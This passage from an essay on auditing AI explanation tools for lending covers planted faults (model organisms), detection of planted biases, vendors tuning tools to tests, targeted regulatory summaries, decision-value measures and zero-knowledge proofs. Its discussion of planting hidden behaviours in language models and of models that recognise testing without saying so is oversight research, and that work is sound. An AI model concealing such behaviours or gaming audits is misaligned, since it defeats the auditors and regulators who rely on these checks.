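A planted fault is useful only if it is about as hard to find as an accidental one, and there is good evidence that it often isn't. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models harmless habits, such as favouring Italian dishes or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They trained each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training until nearly all the versions showed the habit about equally often.

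The tools still did far better on some versions than on others, and which version was easiest depended on the habit, the tool and the underlying model. One tool identified the habit 41 percent of the time on average on one set of models, but only 16 percent on another set that had acquired the same habits in a different way. If an auditor plants every fault in the same way, her results will therefore partly reflect how she planted them.

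The best results in that study generally came from comparing the altered model with the original, but a lender that suspects a fault in its credit model seldom has a copy without the fault to compare it with.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends comparing the altered model with the original before using it in a test. The paper checks whether the altered model still knows as much and converses as well, whether a judge can tell its written reasoning from the original's, and whether its internal activity reveals the fault. One published set of models kept about 86 percent of the original's score for conversation and only 47 percent for natural reasoning.

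Researchers planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in medical models and had an AI agent audit the 163 models in which the bias had taken hold. All three internal tools helped to find the racial bias, but one of them made the age bias harder to find. Damage to the model did not have a consistent effect either. One tool revealed less about the sex bias in models that conversed better, but more about the racial bias in models that kept more medical knowledge. These are correlations, so something other than the damage may explain them.

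Karvonen and colleagues planted no behaviours, and their result is the most discouraging for vendors of internal tools. They gave an AI predictor three tools, including Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, that had helped in earlier exercises with planted behaviours. None improved its predictions of what an edited prompt would do. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after an AI spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

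The researchers suggest that the difference arises because a planted behaviour often shows up inside the model as a concept unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor only has to look for whatever is out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually something in the prompt itself. The tools picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's text explicitly linked the two for only 0.6 percent of the real effects.

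They also re-examined four published cases in which the autoencoder had helped explain odd behaviour, including the English questions answered in Russian. A language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a vendor's success stories are stronger evidence if someone has checked what an expert would have guessed without the tool.

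This test covers only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can change, and in those cases a buyer could simply make the edit. Internal tools might do better where no such edit exists, for example in finding out whether a model has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested. But nobody can easily score the tools in those cases.

On the present evidence, I would give more weight to a tool's failure to find planted faults than to its success. If a tool can't find an artificial fault in a small model with ten named inputs, it is unlikely to do better on a lender's real model, whereas passing the test shows only that it can find the kinds of faults the auditor planted.

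### Vendors that prepare for the test

Once a test decides who gets a contract, vendors will tune their tools to it, and this can be cheap. Zhong and colleagues spent about $600 to have an AI agent try to improve on the existing tools for about 25 hours. It ran 78 experiments and raised accuracy from 80.7 to 82.7 percent on the task it practised on, and from 79.2 to 80.6 percent on tasks it had not seen. Most of these gains were within the margin of error. They did carry over to new tasks, but a vendor could also train its tool to recognise the traces left by a particular planting method, which would not help a customer.

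The best protection is to keep the faults secret until the test is over and plant new ones for the next round, using several methods and preferably several people. The auditor can then publish the old faults so that others can check her work. The realism checks need similar care, because Wang and colleagues warn that they measure realism only indirectly and that somebody could optimise a model to score well on them.

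### Looking where someone has a reason to hide

An auditor can't plant every possible fault, so she has to decide where to look. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) argues that she should start from the conflict of interest between her and the company she audits. The paper considers a regulator overseeing a lender whose credit model is too complex to inspect in full. The regulator sees only a summary of how the model treats a few inputs, and can require changes to that treatment.

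Most explanation tools are designed to summarise as much of a model's behaviour as possible. Suppose a hiring model scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have a gap in their employment. Both facts affect the score equally, but half of applicants have a degree and 30 percent have a gap. If the summary has room for only one fact, a general tool will report the degree, because it varies more between applicants. But if the employer is worried about bias against women, and women are more likely than men to have a gap, the employer needs to know about the gap, which a tool targeted at that concern would report.

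Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested the idea on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 inputs. They simulated a lender that wanted only accurate predictions and a regulator that also wanted a smaller gap between white and minority applicants. The general version of the summary covered the five inputs that best predicted repayment, and the targeted version covered the five that best predicted which group a person belonged to.

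| Rule for the lender | Lead of white applicants in approval rate, in points | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, no oversight | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Only a simple model with five inputs | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Any model, overseen through the general summary | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Any model, overseen through the targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.103 |

The targeted summary removed the gap, and the model still predicted better than the simple one. This is an argument against requiring lenders to use only models that anyone can read. The mathematics also shows that such a requirement would be right when the regulator's ideal model is easier to summarise than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want.

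The regulator in this simulation knew what the conflict was and could trust the summary it received. Five inputs chosen to reveal racial disparities might not show that a lender steers profitable customers towards expensive loans. The researchers also had to estimate people's race from their names and addresses. An auditor testing refusal letters should plant faults where the lender would least like to find them, such as a penalty on an input closely correlated with ethnic group, and check whether the tool reports them as readily as it reports high debt.

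### Does the explanation improve a decision?

A buyer may care less about how a model works than about making better decisions with it. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should name a decision it improves and show how. The decision needs a set of possible actions, an outcome that is uncertain when the action is chosen, and a score for each action once the outcome is known.

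Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and a co-author define three measures of an explanation's value. Suppose loan officers decide whether to approve applicants, and their decisions are scored by the lender's average profit per applicant.

- **The theoretical value** is the most that information about individual applicants could add. If approving everyone earns $250 and a perfect decision-maker with the full files would earn $400, it is $150. If it were $5, no explanation could help much, and the experiment would not be worth running.
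- **The potential complementary value** is what the files could add to the officers' own judgement. If a perfect decision-maker who knew only the officers' predictions would earn $340, the files could add another $60.
- **The behavioural value** is what happens when some officers, chosen at random, get the explanations. If they earn $335 and the others earn $320, it is $15.

Officers with explanations still earn $65 less than they could, so either the explanation is poor or they need training to use it. Without the upper limit, nobody could tell whether the $15 gain was disappointing or close to the most possible.

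The software computes most explanations from the file and the model's output, which the decision-maker already has. Such explanations can therefore help only people who do not make full use of that information.

A refusal letter should help the applicant decide what to change. To test this, an auditor could give volunteers real letters, let each choose one realistic change to the file, and run the model to see who would now get the loan. A second group would choose without seeing the reasons. Comparing the groups would show whether the letters help people, as Congress wanted, but not whether the reasons are true. Advising everyone to pay down debt, for example, might help most applicants while misstating why the model had refused many of them.

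### Proof that the vendor ran the calculation

A lender can show that it computed an explanation properly without revealing its model. It first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model that the lender cannot later match to a different model. With each decision, it sends the applicant a zero-knowledge proof, which is cryptographic evidence she can check without seeing the model. The proof shows that the committed model produced the decision and that the lender used a stated method to compute the explanation from the same model. In 2025 Chhavi Yadav and colleagues showed how to do this for versions of LIME.

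Such a proof would stop a lender from using one model for decisions and a more presentable one for explanations. Goethals and colleagues feared that a lender could also rerun the software until it got a convenient answer. Requiring the lender to commit to the settings and random numbers in advance would prevent this, but the lender could still choose a convenient method at the outset.

The proof also doesn't show that the method is faithful. It would have certified LIME's worst reasons in the FinRegLab comparison as readily as good ones. The buyer gains verifiability, but in laboratory experiments verifiability alone did little to keep sellers honest.

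### What access each test needs

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Predict the effect of a change | Permission to run the model many times on altered inputs |
| Planted faults | A copy of the model that she can retrain, suitable data and the vendor's tool |
| Planted faults, for tools that read internal activity | The same, plus the model's parameters |
| Targeted summary | The model's outputs for a representative sample, and data on the conflict, such as applicants' ethnic group |
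| Effect on a decision | Explanations, people to use them and a way to score their choices |
| Cryptographic proof | To check it, only the proof and the published commitment; to produce it, the whole model |

A lender that rents its model can run the first test if the contract allows enough queries. It usually can't plant faults in the model itself, but several small lenders could pay for tests on a substitute model of the same type, trained on similar data. The results would be weaker evidence about their own models, since a tool that works on one model may fail on another. The only test an applicant can run is checking a proof, if the lender supplies one.

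Even a buyer without data scientists can ask a vendor the following questions and show the answers to someone who has the expertise:

1. Which version of our model, and which applicants, does your claim about accuracy cover?
2. If we change an input that your explanation names, what should happen, and how often has that prediction been wrong?
3. How well can people predict the model's decisions without your explanations?
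4. How many planted faults has the tool faced, how many did it miss, and had your engineers seen them before?
5. How often does it report a fault in a sound model?
6. Who chooses the method and its settings, and can they change them after seeing an explanation?
7. May a tester of our choice repeat these tests on our model and publish the results?
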